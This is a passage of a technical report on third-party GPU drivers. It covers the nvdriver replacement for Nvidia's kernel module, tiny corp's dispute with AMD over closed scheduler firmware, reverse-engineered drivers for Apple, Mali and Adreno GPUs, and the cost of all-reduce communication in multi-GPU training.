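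The project mainly aims to remove restrictions that Nvidia places on cheaper products. Hartford argues that Nvidia's driver locks features by market segment even when the chip supports them. His goals include direct transfers between consumer cards, sharing one GPU among virtual machines, and enabling features that Nvidia restricted on its cryptocurrency mining cards. He also claims support for every generation from Maxwell to Rubin, including the older chips that neither Nova nor Nvidia's open modules can run.

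The published test used a server with eight Tesla V100s, data-centre GPUs from 2017 that have no GSP. The figures below are the developer's own, as reported in Gerke's *NVIDIA-Treiber per Reverse Engineering nachgebaut*.

| Measure | Nvidia's driver 580.178.04 | nvdriver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory clock | 877.5 MHz | 1,107 MHz | 26.2% |
| Memory bandwidth, per GPU | 821.85 GB/s | 1,041.72 GB/s | 26.8% |
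| 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores | – | – | 9.7% |
| Prompt processing in llama.cpp | – | – | 12.3% |

The bandwidth figures come from STREAM Triad, a benchmark that multiplies one array by a number, adds a second array and stores the result. It does very little arithmetic for each number it moves, so its speed depends almost entirely on memory. Bandwidth rose by nearly the same percentage as the memory clock, so other differences between the drivers account for only about half a percent. Gerke confirms that the two drivers deliver about the same bandwidth at equal clock speeds.

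The gain in llama.cpp has the same explanation. If the higher clock shortened only the time spent waiting for memory, a 12.3% gain means that prompt processing spent a little over half its time waiting. The test in effect ran an ordinary V100 at the memory speed of the V100S, a faster version that Nvidia sold later. Some users had stability problems, and the developers have since turned the higher clock off by default, so nvdriver should perform about the same as Nvidia's driver with default settings.

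Matching Nvidia's driver is still a strong result for a project only a few days old. Cybernews reports the project's claim that the eight-GPU server passed its CUDA checks and ran PyTorch jobs across several GPUs. Few kernel drivers from outside Nvidia have run the normal CUDA stack. Linuxiac points out that nobody has independently verified the performance claims, and that the V100 has had by far the most testing.

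The claims for other GPUs are much weaker. A Russian report, *Для видеокарт GeForce появился альтернативный драйвер, разработанный энтузиастами* (2026), lists only an RTX 3090, an RTX 4060 and a laptop RTX 3050 Ti as other cards the developers tested. For many other families, IlSoftware.it's *nvdriver sfida i driver NVIDIA* reports only offline checks or unfinished validation. Gerke mentions a user's successful CUDA tests on an RTX 4090 and system crashes on other cards. Support for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, seems to be a goal.

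It's also unclear how the team wrote the code. Tom's Hardware calls nvdriver a clean-room implementation, which usually means the programmers worked from a description of the original and never saw its code. Other reports describe AI-assisted reverse engineering of Nvidia's module. Both could be true if the team kept the reverse engineering separate from writing the new code, but no outsider has verified that it did. If it didn't, Nvidia might have grounds for a copyright claim, and companies would be wise to avoid the driver until this is clearer. The reports by Gerke, Linuxiac and Tom's Hardware include no response from Nvidia.

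nvdriver raised the V100's memory clock by replacing a single kernel module, so nothing below that module prevented the change. This is direct evidence that a vendor's limit in a kernel driver lasts only until someone writes another driver. The result may not carry over to newer GPUs. From Turing onwards, the GSP can take over much of the work that the kernel module does on a V100, and nvdriver still loads Nvidia's firmware. Hartford's tests on the V100 cannot show whether that firmware would accept the same changes.

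## AMD's open driver and its closed scheduler firmware

Hartford's team had to reverse-engineer an Nvidia kernel module before it could write a replacement. Developers can read, change and rebuild AMD's kernel driver, amdgpu, because its source code is public. The closed code in AMD's stack is the firmware, which became the subject of a public dispute in 2024, when training runs kept crashing at tiny corp.

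### What AMD publishes and what it ships as binaries

amdgpu is part of Linux, the ROCm runtime is public, and LLVM's open back end produces the machine code. AMD also offers instruction set manuals that go back to the R600, a GPU from 2006. They describe each type of instruction both as text and as bits, which is the information that Nvidia's reverse engineers had to recover by experiment. For its newer architectures, RDNA for consumer cards and CDNA for data centres, AMD adds machine-readable versions and example code for decoding instructions.

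According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Core Driver Infrastructure*, amdgpu has a component for each block of the hardware and starts the blocks one after another. Several blocks contain small processors with their own firmware:

| Processor or block | What its firmware does |
|---|---|
| MEC (Micro Engine Compute) | Controls the compute queues and launches GPU kernels from them |
| MES (Micro Engine Scheduler) | Assigns queues to the hardware |
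| SMU (System Management Unit) | Sets clocks and voltages and manages heat and power |
| PSP (Platform Security Processor) | Checks and loads the other blocks' firmware, and runs trusted applications such as HDCP, the copy protection for video |

AMD ships this firmware as separate binary files. Geerling's *AMD Radeon PRO W7700 running on Raspberry Pi* gives download commands for one card's files, which include two for MES, one for MEC, one for the trusted applications and others for the graphics command processors.

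### How MES shares the GPU among programs

A queue that a program creates is a ring of commands in memory. The GPU can run it only while it occupies a hardware queue, a set of registers that holds the ring's address and the current positions in it. Each GPU has a limited number of hardware queues, divided among pipes, and each pipe runs one queue at a time.

AMD's *Micro Engine Scheduler Specification* (2024) describes scheduling on two levels. MES selects the queues that occupy the slots, and a hardware unit called the queue manager switches among the occupied slots on each pipe. Suppose a GPU has eight compute slots, and two programs of equal priority create six queues each:

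1. For each new queue, amdgpu sends MES a 256-byte command. It contains the address of the program's page table, the queue's doorbell and the minimum time the program should get on the GPU.
2. MES adds the queue to one of its 12 lists, one for each combination of three queue types and four priority levels.
3. MES copies the saved state of eight queues from memory into the eight slots. The other four queues wait in memory.
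4. The queue manager connects one occupied slot on each pipe, and MEC launches the GPU kernels from that queue. When the queue's time slice ends or it runs out of work, the queue manager connects the next one.
5. Because four queues are still waiting, MES also has to empty slots. It stops a queue, waits until a bit in the slot's registers shows that the queue is inactive, saves its state to memory and loads a waiting queue.

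MES also has to detect when a waiting queue receives new work, since that queue has no slot of its own. A program can signal this by ringing a shared doorbell. Otherwise, MES periodically checks the waiting queues' positions in memory.

With one program and one queue, steps 2 to 5 reduce to filling a single slot once. MES is therefore nearly unnecessary on a machine that only trains one model, though it is essential on a shared computer.

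### Why a hang is hard to diagnose from outside

The fifth step can fail because a slot is free only when its queue has stopped. A GPU kernel that never finishes, or a fault in the memory it uses, can keep the queue from stopping. By default, MES allows two seconds to remove a queue. The amdgpu driver can change that limit and switch off the firmware's automatic hang detection.

On older GPUs, amdgpu used a control queue to assign other queues to slots. MES took over that job on GFX 11, the generation that includes the RX 7900 XTX, and on newer ones. If MES stops responding on these cards, amdgpu can no longer add, remove or suspend any program's queues in the normal way, so a fault in one program can freeze the whole GPU.

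A user in the forum thread *AMD GPU MES Timeouts Causing System Hangs on Framework Laptop 13* described one such crash. Chrome caused a page fault (an access to an invalid memory address), and the graphics queue timed out. amdgpu then sent MES a request to reset the queue, but MES did not respond and the reset failed. The bug report *7900XTX* describes similar hangs during ordinary web browsing with Firefox, on a 2023 version of Linux.

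These individual reports don't establish how often such hangs happen or that MES was at fault. In the laptop crash, the first error was a page fault, and MES may have stopped responding because the GPU was already stuck. MES appears in the log because amdgpu was waiting for it. Outsiders can read amdgpu's source to see which message it sent, but they need the firmware's source or a record of its internal state to find out why MES didn't respond.

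Without either, people usually try a different binary. A reply in the laptop thread advised the user to replace one MES file with a newer version, rebuild the files that Linux loads at start-up and check that the version number had risen. An update can also make things worse. In *Random GPU hangs after latest amdgpu firmware update*, the owner of a 7900 XTX reports hangs that started with firmware files from January 2024.

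### tiny corp's demand and AMD's answer

tiny corp had designed its first tinybox, a $15,000 computer for AI work, around six RX 7900 XTX cards. In early March 2024 it reported training runs that crashed with MES errors and called on AMD to open the firmware, as told in Phoronix's *Lisa Su Says The "Team Is On It"*. George Hotz, the company's founder, offered two things in return. He would fix a bug in LLVM, and he would write a fuzzer, a program that looks for crashes by sending random inputs, for AMD's runtime interface.

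Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, replied publicly that her team was working on a solution. TechPowerUp's *Dr. Lisa Su Responds to TinyBox's Radeon RX 7900 XTX GPU Firmware* (2024) reports that AMD sent new firmware binaries within hours, and that a training run then lasted almost five hours without a crash. Few customers would get such attention from a chip maker's chief executive. The LLVM bug, by contrast, was in open code that Hotz could have fixed without anyone's permission.

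After a call with AMD, Hotz said he would commit to the Radeon cards only if AMD published a plan for opening the firmware and fixed the training bug, as quoted in TechPowerUp's *Tiny Corp. CEO Expresses "70% Confidence" in AMD Open-Sourcing Certain GPU Firmware* (2024). The code for scheduling and managing the memory hierarchy had to be open, but HDCP could stay closed. He also wanted a firmware build that outsiders could easily reproduce and install. He asked for the same with amdgpu, which was open source but had been hard for his team to rebuild.

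On 19 March, ten days after that report, tiny corp paused its work on AMD cards. In posts reproduced in TechPowerUp's *Tiny Corp. Pauses Development of AMD Radeon GPU-based Tinybox AI Cluster* (2024), the company complained that it could not save the state of a hung GPU for inspection. It now blamed the command processor as well as MES, and called the firmware "complex, undocumented, closed source, and signed". It preferred Tenstorrent's products, whose faults it felt able to find and fix itself, and it began to consider Intel and Nvidia cards. Soon afterwards it offered an AMD version of the tinybox again, but warned in a post quoted by TechPowerUp that the driver still crashed and sometimes hung. The same post announced tinygrad's KFD back end, which Kuehling later reviewed.

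On 4 April, AMD set a target of the end of May for releasing MES documentation and promised that source code would follow "for external review and feedback" (Larabel, 2024, *AMD Working To Release MES Documentation & Source Code*). Larabel warned that legal review can take a long time and sometimes ends without publication, and noted that the promise did not cover the GPU's many other blocks. Later that month, AMD said it would open more parts of its Radeon software during the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD pushes forward with its Radeon stack open-sourcing plans*, tiny corp called the MES news "a red herring" and asked for documentation of the hardware scheduler, which it suspected of causing the deadlocks.

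### What the MES document contained

AMD released the MES document in mid-May, slightly early. Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation* describes a 54-page PDF for RDNA3 that anyone could download without a non-disclosure agreement, and reports that the source code still seemed to be in legal review. TechPowerUp's *AMD Documents the Firmware of its GPU Scheduler* (2024) presents the document as a substitute for source code that AMD had declined to open, probably to protect its hardware designs. Phoronix's account fits AMD's April statement better.

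The document explains the two levels of scheduling and defines the commands that amdgpu can send. The explanation of the scheduling rules was more useful than the command formats, which an open driver already has to contain in order to send the commands. The sections on logging were also useful. MES can record the commands, events and interrupts it has handled, so a developer can at least see the last thing it did before a hang. The log does not contain the state of the whole GPU, which tiny corp had asked for. AMD calls the document an overview, not a programming guide.

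The document is free to download, but AMD's terms allow readers to consult it only to plan a product that works with AMD hardware or to send AMD feedback. They forbid copying any part of it or passing it on.

By then tiny corp had largely lost interest. Tom's Hardware's *AMD responds to buggy AI software complaints, releases firmware documentation* quotes tiny corp as saying it already bypassed MES and most of MEC. The later AM driver also fills its queue slot without MES. tiny corp also wrote its own documentation of the 7900 XTX, which, according to SourcePulse's *7900xtx*, covers the micro engines and how the security processor loads firmware.

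Avoiding MES removed one possible cause of the crashes and did not have to wait for legal review. But it was only a partial answer, because tiny corp had also blamed the command processor, which includes MEC. The company's posts from this period don't give crash rates with or without MES, so it's unclear how much of the instability came from the scheduler.

### Relations after 2024

That June, tiny corp offered to enter AMD's data-centre GPU, the MI300X, in MLPerf, the industry's standard speed tests for AI hardware, in exchange for a million dollars and two machines. AMD refused, according to Wccftech's *AMD Shows Reluctance With Instinct MI300X AI Accelerators & Its Performance*.

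By March 2025 AMD had agreed to send two MI300X machines. In *AMD YOLO*, Hotz (writing as geohot, 2025) said that AMD had passed his "cultural test" and that he no longer expected it to ruin its own software. tiny corp later posted that, after negotiations over a $2 million deal, it had signed a contract with AMD for an MLPerf entry, with no confidentiality clause. A year after *AMD YOLO*, an AMD vice president said tinygrad's driver had inspired his own.

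The change seems to have come from AMD treating tiny corp as a partner and from tiny corp deciding to write its own driver. In his 2025 post, Hotz does not credit AMD with opening the scheduler. He claims instead that tiny corp has a "fully sovereign" AMD stack, having rewritten everything from the hardware to PyTorch except LLVM. This is a fair description of the software that runs on the CPU, but it is too strong for the whole stack, because tiny corp's AM driver still loads AMD's firmware. The post also has an investor's slant, since Hotz argues that either Nvidia's shares are overpriced or AMD's are too cheap.

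tinygrad has since extended the bypass to data-centre cards. Phoronix reports that version 0.12 added the MI300 and MI350 series to AM, so the refurbished MI300X tinybox can probably run without amdgpu, even though tinygrad's documentation leaves those cards out.

In late 2025, ordinary users could still only swap one firmware binary for another. The laptop thread includes crashes on Fedora 43 and Ubuntu 25.10, both released that autumn. Documentation has improved, and the Linux kernel documentation's *MicroEngine Scheduler (MES)* now explains that MES never interrupts the kernel driver's queues but moves programs' queues in and out of slots.

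### Should the firmware be open?

AMD's public statements in this dispute do not explain why the firmware was closed, so the case for keeping it closed has to come from how the hardware works. The most obvious reason is security. MES loads each program's page table address along with its queue, so a faulty or malicious scheduler could undermine the separation between users of a shared GPU. That is a good reason to control which firmware a cloud provider's GPUs accept, but a weaker reason to hide the source, because AMD could publish the code and still have the security processor accept only signed builds. AMD has published firmware source for its server processors on similar terms, including the code behind SEV, which encrypts the memory of virtual machines.

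A second reason to keep firmware closed is that it can contain licensed or secret code. This clearly applies to HDCP, but AMD keeps the trusted applications that handle HDCP in a different file from MES, and Hotz had said from the start that HDCP could stay closed. AMD may have other code in MES that it cannot license to the public, which would explain a long legal review. A competitor could also learn details of the surrounding hardware from a scheduler's source code, including the workarounds for the hardware's faults.

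Modified firmware would also make support harder for AMD, because engineers who receive a crash report need to know which version was running. Modified power firmware could damage the card, since it sets voltages. The scheduler firmware poses no comparable danger to the hardware.

The developers' best argument for opening the firmware is that it would help diagnose faults. Most of AMD's stack is open, so when a training run hangs, a capable team can check its own GPU kernels, the compiler, the runtime and amdgpu, but not the firmware. With the source, the team could at least determine whether the firmware was at fault. Hotz also argued that access to the scheduler would make neural networks run faster, but this is less convincing for a machine running one program, where MES has little to do.

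tiny corp asked for two separate things, the source code and the ability to install changed firmware. Source code alone would have helped with diagnosis. To try out a fix, though, the company would also have needed AMD to sign the new build or to relax the signature check, since the security processor validates each firmware file before loading it. Publishing the scheduler's source and signing test builds for selected developers would have met most of tiny corp's needs without opening customers' machines to unsigned code.

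### How AMD's openness compares with Nvidia's

| Layer | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries | Open, including rocBLAS and Composable Kernel | cuBLAS and cuDNN closed, CUTLASS open |
| Instruction set | Manuals and machine-readable files | No full specification |
| Final stage of the compiler | Open, in LLVM | ptxas closed; NAK is an independent alternative |
| Runtime and userspace driver | Open | Closed |
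| Kernel driver | Open, part of Linux | Open modules for Turing and later |
| Firmware | Signed binaries | Signed binaries |

AMD's advantage is largest in the instruction set, the compiler and the runtime. Outsiders can start from AMD's manuals and source code instead of doing years of experiments like those behind NAK.

AMD's and Nvidia's kernel drivers are closer in openness, but outsiders can do more with AMD's amdgpu, which works with ROCm, Mesa and tinygrad. Nvidia ties its kernel modules to one release of its own userspace software.

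Neither AMD nor Nvidia gives outsiders control of its firmware, but AMD's firmware does less of the driver's work than Nvidia's GSP firmware. AM doesn't use MES, so a usage limit in MES would not affect programs that run on AM, although a limit in MEC would. AMD has already moved queue assignment from amdgpu to MES, and if a future GPU let only MES assign queues to hardware slots, AM would have to use MES too.

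## Reverse-engineered drivers for Apple, Arm Mali and Qualcomm GPUs

AMD's manuals and open compiler gave tinygrad's developers a starting point, but Apple, Arm and Qualcomm offered nothing comparable when outsiders began writing drivers for their GPUs. Apple builds its GPUs into Macs and phones, Arm licenses its Mali designs to other chip makers, and Qualcomm puts its Adreno GPUs into the Snapdragon chips in many Android phones. Free drivers now exist for all three families, and their developers started by studying how the vendors' drivers behaved.

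### Recording what the vendor's driver sends

A closed userspace driver must place its commands in memory the GPU can read and ask the kernel driver to run them. On Linux and Android, a reverse engineer can write a small library that loads into a test program and intercepts these requests. When the program submits work, the library saves a copy of all the memory it shares with the GPU. Rosenzweig (2021), in *Dissecting the Apple M1 GPU, part I*, describes using this method on Mali GPUs and then on Apple's M1, and credits the free driver projects Lima, Freedreno and nouveau with pioneering it.

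macOS uses different, undocumented requests for graphics. Rosenzweig had to identify the three that mattered, which allocate memory, create a command buffer and submit it. The first two reveal which memory the GPU can see, and the third shows when to copy it.

The next step is to change one thing and compare the copies. Suppose a test program launches 4,096 groups of threads and then 8,192, and the two copies differ in a single number:

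```
4,096 groups    00000fff
8,192 groups    00001fff
```

In decimal, these are 4,095 and 8,191, so the field holds the number of groups minus one. The same kind of comparison reveals the instruction encodings, as it did for Nvidia's SASS. The M1's instruction set is easier for a compiler to target than Nvidia's, because the hardware seems to handle instruction timing itself.

Comparing the vendor driver's outputs can't reveal a feature that the driver never uses. To find such features, Rosenzweig's *Dissecting the Apple M1 GPU, part IV* suggests looking for gaps in the known formats and guessing what fills them. For example, if a field is 1 for 16-bit numbers and 2 for 32-bit numbers, 0 might select 8-bit numbers, which a developer could test on the GPU.

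Developers can then replace the vendor's driver piece by piece. Less than a month after starting on the M1, Rosenzweig drew a triangle using handwritten machine code and custom command buffers (*Dissecting the Apple M1 GPU, part II*, 2021). The program still used Apple's kernel driver, so work on the userspace driver did not have to wait for a new kernel driver.

Writing a replacement kernel driver requires a recording from a lower level. CCC's conference abstract *Asahi Linux* (2025) reports that the Asahi Linux project ran macOS on a thin hypervisor, a layer of software between the operating system and the hardware. The hypervisor logged each access to the hardware's registers, so the developers did not need to study disassembled Apple code.

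Finally, the developers run a large set of tests called a conformance suite. It comes from Khronos, the industry group behind OpenGL, OpenCL and Vulkan. OpenGL is an older graphics interface, and OpenGL ES is its version for phones and similar devices. On one Mali GPU, the suite mostly exposed timing faults between the CPU and GPU, along with rare combinations of formats and operations that nobody had tested thoroughly, according to Collabora's *Taming the Panthor*.

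### Apple: a new driver for Apple's firmware

In December 2020, Hector Martin started Asahi Linux, the project to run Linux on Apple's Macs. Only a few people wrote its GPU driver. Alyssa Rosenzweig wrote most of the userspace part, and Dougall Johnson documented the instruction set. A developer who goes by Asahi Lina began work on the kernel driver in April 2022.

*Tales of the M1 GPU* (Asahi Lina, 2022) describes an unusual design in which the GPU contains a complete ARM processor running Apple's firmware. The firmware handles scheduling, power, fault recovery and temperature measurement. Apple's kernel driver writes data structures into shared memory for the firmware to act on, and never accesses the GPU hardware itself. There are more than 100 of these structures, and the ones that configure the GPU at start-up have almost 1,000 fields.

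The firmware doesn't check the data it receives. A wrong pointer can crash it, and the user then has to reboot the machine. The structures also share an address space with the firmware and contain pointers to each other, so an application that could write them directly could disrupt other applications. Launches on an Apple GPU therefore go through the kernel driver, whereas a CUDA program rings the doorbell itself.

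To experiment quickly, Asahi Lina first wrote the driver in Python and ran it on a second computer that controlled the Mac over USB. The final driver, written in Rust, was started on 18 August 2022 and drew its first cube on 24 September. It ran a full desktop a few days later, after fixes for a few logic errors and one memory-management fault. Asahi Lina credits Rust for the small number of bugs, but had already worked out how to communicate with the firmware using the Python prototype, so the project is not a clean comparison between Rust and C.

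Apple releases its driver and GPU firmware together, so it doesn't need to keep the structures they share stable. Asahi Lina had to make more than 100 changes to support a second firmware version. The project now chooses one firmware version for each generation of Mac. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) for Linux 7.2 lists macOS 13.5 for the M1 and M2 and macOS 14.8.3 for the M3.

The first public version of Asahi Linux's driver for Apple GPUs came out in December 2022. Rosenzweig (2025) dates full OpenGL 4.6 conformance to January 2024. The project's Vulkan driver, Honeykrisp, reached Vulkan 1.3 conformance later that year, within weeks of the first work on it. In October 2024, Asahi Linux announced that it shipped the only conformant OpenGL, OpenCL and Vulkan drivers for Apple's hardware. By the time Rosenzweig left the project in August 2025, Mesa included both the OpenGL and Vulkan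 userspace drivers.

Linux still does not include the kernel driver, so users get it through Asahi's own version of the kernel. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) for Linux 7.1 describes how the developers took one step towards submitting it by moving the GPU's start-up into m1n1, the project's bootloader. They did this partly so that the kernel driver would no longer have to handle the floating-point numbers in Apple's start-up data.

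| Apple chips | Linux support in late 2026 | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| M1, M2 | Almost all hardware works | Full acceleration |
| M3 | Available to all users since November | First triangle drawn |
| M4, A18 Pro | Basic start-up support due in Linux 7.4 | No driver |
| M4 Pro, M4 Max, M5 | Patches that reach a text console | No driver |

The M3's GPU differs greatly from its predecessors. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) for Linux 7.3 credits three new contributors, Alyssa Millburn, Anna Maniscalco and TellowKrinkle, with starting the GPU and drawing a triangle, almost three years after Apple began selling M3 Macs. In *M2*, Calligeros (2026) warned new M3 users not to expect fast or power-efficient 3D graphics.

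On the M4, macOS won't start without a protected component that manages memory tables, which stopped the project's hypervisor from working. Sven Peter modified the hypervisor to emulate the environment the component needs. For the M5, the project runs macOS and two of its security components in three virtual machines side by side. The developers can again record what macOS does on both chips, so a GPU driver is possible, though nobody has announced one.

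### Arm Mali: from a school project to a partnership

Rosenzweig began reverse-engineering the Midgard generation of Mali GPUs in 2017, while still in high school. That work grew into Panfrost, the free OpenGL driver for Mali GPUs. Collabora's *A helping Arm for Panfrost* credits Marty Plummer with the original kernel driver. From the start of 2019, Tomeu Vizoso developed it into the driver now in Linux, and Boris Brezillon and others soon joined him.

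Arm's managers had earlier shown no interest in working with free drivers. CNX Software's *Arm Officially Supports Panfrost Open-Source Mali GPU Driver Development* (2020) reports that this changed in September 2020. Collabora said that Arm was now providing information and documentation for Panfrost, which until then had been "an almost entirely independent self-funded effort". Two months later, Rosenzweig's *From Panfrost to production, a tale of Open Source graphics* (2020) described the reverse-engineered understanding of the hardware as superseded by official information.

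Arm's help did not cover everything at first. Collabora spent about a month working out the next generation's instructions on a Samsung Galaxy S21 phone, according to CNX Software's *Mali-G78 GPU’s Valhall instruction set documentation released after reverse-engineering work*. It published a machine-readable description of them, along with an assembler and a disassembler.

Arm later extended the partnership, and its engineers Steven Price and Liviu Dudau helped Brezillon write Panthor, the kernel driver for newer Mali GPUs. In these GPUs, a microcontroller with its own firmware handles communication with the driver. Panfrost conforms to OpenGL ES on the Mali-G52, G57 and G610 but not on other models, according to Mesa's *Panfrost*.

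The Vulkan driver, PanVK, took longer. Mesa accepted an experimental version in June 2021 (GamingOnLinux, *More Vulkan goodness arrives in Mesa with the PanVK driver for Arm*, 2021). With Mesa 25, Collabora considered it good enough to enable by default on the G610 and G310. *PanVK is officially Vulkan 1.1 conformant* (Faye-Lund, 2025) announced the first conformance result on the G610 in April 2025, and conformance with version 1.2 followed about six weeks later. Arm submitted both results. PanVK now supports Vulkan 1.4, but two older GPU generations still lag and one had no support (Collabora, *PanVK now supports Vulkan 1.4*).

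*Upstreaming Tyr* (Brouwer, 2026) describes Tyr, a Rust version of Panthor. Its developers already know how to control the hardware, so they can concentrate on Rust. By Linux 7.3, a year after its first code entered Linux, Tyr could start the GPU's microcontroller but not yet replace Panthor. It has about 3,700 lines, six of which use operations that Rust's compiler can't check. Much of the progress depended on general-purpose Rust code for managing GPU memory, which Asahi Lina originally wrote for the Apple driver.

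### Qualcomm Adreno: Freedreno, Turnip and tinygrad

Rob Clark started Freedreno, the free OpenGL driver for Adreno GPUs, in 2012, without documentation from Qualcomm. Turnip is its Vulkan counterpart, and both are part of Mesa. Qualcomm's attitude gradually changed, and its engineers now contribute to msm, the Linux kernel driver that both use. Linux 7.4 adds basic support for two Qualcomm chips that don't yet have product names, according to Phoronix's *Initial Support For The Apple M4 & Apple A18 Pro Make It Into Linux 7.4*. That would be difficult without Qualcomm's cooperation, but it is weak evidence of cooperation on GPUs because it concerns the chips as a whole.

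tinygrad has a separate back end for Qualcomm's 6xx series of GPUs, built on the same command-queue interface as its AMD and Nvidia back ends. Its best-known use is at comma.ai, a driver-assistance company that Hotz founded before tiny corp. comma.ai's device uses a Snapdragon 845 phone chip with an Adreno 630 GPU, and tinygrad runs the driving models there in place of Qualcomm's neural-network toolkit. A driving device has to process camera images continuously, so this is better evidence of reliability than a short demonstration. The GPU still runs Qualcomm's firmware.

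The back end can also share data with Qualcomm's OpenCL software without copying it, which helps when camera images are already in GPU memory. The program in tinygrad's example reads the buffer's GPU address from byte 160 of an internal OpenCL data structure. OpenCL's public interface doesn't define that position, so a new version of Qualcomm's library could move the address and break the program.

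### How well AI programs run on these drivers

The drivers have passed conformance tests for interfaces that AI programs can use. On the M1, Karol Herbst passed the OpenCL 3.0 tests using Rusticl and Rosenzweig's compiler. llama.cpp has Vulkan and OpenCL back ends, so it can run on a free driver that provides the features it needs.

The speed of these drivers is much less certain. Rosenzweig's 2025 account describes the Apple driver's performance as, in effect, not too bad, but gives no benchmarks, and the project has tuned the driver mainly for games. Qualcomm contributed an OpenCL back end for Adreno GPUs to llama.cpp, but people normally run it on Qualcomm's closed driver, so results from it don't show how fast Freedreno or Turnip is.

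Memory bandwidth limits how fast a GPU can generate text, whichever driver it uses. An M1 can read about 68 GB per second, so it can't exceed about 15 tokens per second when it runs the 8-billion-parameter model from Ziskind's test, generating one token at a time. The RTX 5090 in that test can read memory about 26 times as fast.

### People, time and vendor help

Two principal developers, one of them a student who also had a job working on another driver, produced a usable Apple GPU driver in two years. The kernel part took one person about five months from the first experiments to a working desktop. But both developers were unusually skilled, and Rosenzweig had already learned how to reverse-engineer a GPU by working on Mali.

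Vendor help doesn't fully explain why some drivers were developed faster than others. Even with Arm's help, PanVK took almost four years to go from its first version in Mesa to its first conformance result, while Honeykrisp took only weeks without help from Apple. Rosenzweig could build Honeykrisp on a mature compiler and OpenGL driver and had only a few closely related GPUs to support, whereas the Mali developers had to support several generations. Code shared through Mesa and Linux may have saved the Apple project as much time as documentation would have.

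Vendor help makes a clearer difference for new hardware. Larabel (2026), in *Arm Mali G1 Pro Now Working With Open-Source PanVK & Panfrost Drivers*, reported support for the G1-Pro while the G1 series was still Arm's latest. Without such help, driver work on Apple's M3 GPU had only rendered a first triangle after roughly three years. A driver that depends on volunteers can also lose its experts, as Asahi did when Rosenzweig left.

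### Why control over the firmware matters

The small processor in Apple's video decoder runs whatever firmware the operating system loads, without checking a signature, so outside developers can replace Apple's code. Apple stores the original firmware inside a macOS driver, with a slightly different version for each chip, which would have been awkward for Asahi's installer to extract. The developers instead wrote their own firmware, which only sets up the hardware and handles its interrupts, and put the rest of the work in an open Linux driver. In June 2026 the driver could decode one video format at up to 4K, and two months later it handled three formats.

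The project still uses Apple's GPU firmware, but it can choose which version. Its installer puts a small partial copy of macOS on the disk so that Apple's boot tools accept the Linux installation, and the GPU firmware comes from that copy. The developers can therefore decode one version's structures and keep using that version after Apple releases another.

They have no such choice for firmware that the whole machine shares. The test version of macOS 27 updated the firmware of the chip that manages the battery. After the update, the chip returned one value as one byte instead of four, which Linux could misread as a failed battery and shut the computer down. The fix was simple, but going back to the old firmware would have meant restoring the entire machine.

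Nvidia and AMD sign the firmware for their current GPUs, so outsiders can't replace it as Asahi did for Apple's video decoder. Their GPUs are also far larger. Apple rated the M1's GPU at 2.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second, while an RTX 4090 can perform 165 trillion 16-bit ones. The drivers for Apple, Mali and Adreno GPUs run a single GPU in a phone or laptop. Their developers never had to make thousands of GPUs exchange data or keep a job running when one of them fails, so their success is weak evidence that independent drivers could handle data-centre training.

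## Connecting many GPUs without the vendor's libraries

Training a large model depends on sending data between GPUs quickly, something a phone's GPU driver never has to do at all. Usually each GPU trains its own copy of the model on a different batch of text. It calculates gradients, which specify how to change each weight, and then all the GPUs add up their gradients so that every copy changes in the same way. This operation, an all-reduce, is one form of collective communication, in which many GPUs exchange data together. Doubleword's *InfiniBand, RoCE, and all that* describes it as a barrier where every GPU has to wait before the next step can start.

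GPUs also exchange data in the middle of a step if the model is too large for one GPU. A common method gives each GPU a slice of every weight matrix. Each GPU then has only partial results, which the GPUs have to combine, typically twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

### How long an all-reduce takes

A model with 8 billion weights has 16 GB of gradients at two bytes each. One standard way to add them up across eight GPUs treats the GPUs as a ring, in which each sends data only to the next:

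1. Each GPU divides its gradients into eight pieces of 2 GB.
2. Every GPU sends one piece to the next GPU, which adds it to its own copy of that piece. After seven rounds, each GPU has the complete sum for one piece.
3. The GPUs pass the finished pieces around the ring in seven more rounds, until every GPU has all eight.

Each GPU has then sent 14 pieces, or 28 GB. With N GPUs, S bytes of gradients and a link that carries B bytes per second in each direction, the time is:

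```
time = 2(N - 1)/N × S/B
```

| Link | Speed in each direction | Time for 16 GB on 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe 4, 16 lanes | 32 GB/s | 0.88 s |
| Network card, 400 Gb/s | 50 GB/s | 0.56 s |
| PCIe 5, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s | 0.44 s |
| NVLink on an H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.06 s |
| NVLink on a B200 | 900 GB/s | 0.03 s |

If the arithmetic in a training step takes one second, the exchange over PCIe 4 nearly doubles the step time unless the program can overlap it with the arithmetic. Over an H100's NVLink, the exchange adds about 6%.

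The formula leaves out the delay before each round and the time for the additions. The first factor never exceeds 2, so each GPU in a ring of 1,000 would send about 32 GB, compared with 28 GB in a ring of eight. But the exchange would take 1,998 rounds, and the delays would add up. Some networks avoid part of this communication by doing the additions in the switches. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (Ericson, 2026) describes SHARP, a feature of Nvidia's switches for InfiniBand, a type of fast network common in supercomputers. With SHARP, each of the eight GPUs could send its 16 GB once and receive the sum, instead of sending 28 GB.

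Splitting a model across GPUs requires smaller but far more frequent exchanges. If eight GPUs share a 32-layer model and process 8,192 tokens, each represented by 4,096 two-byte numbers, every exchange combines 67 MB. That takes 3.7 ms over PCIe 4 and 0.26 ms over an H100's NVLink. The 128 exchanges in each training step therefore take 0.47 seconds over PCIe and 0.03 seconds over NVLink. These exchanges are also harder to overlap with computation, because the next layer needs the result.

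### NVLink, NVSwitch and the software that sets them up

NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, and NVSwitch is the chip that joins many NVLinks so that any GPU can reach any other at full speed. In a server with eight H100s, each GPU has 18 links spread over four switch chips. A B200 server has two switch chips, with nine links from each GPU to each chip. Once the links are running, a GPU kernel can read and write another GPU's memory. Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025) calls this the basic requirement for programming several GPUs together. In the paper's B200 server, all traffic between GPUs goes over NVLink, and PCIe carries only traffic to the CPU or to other machines.

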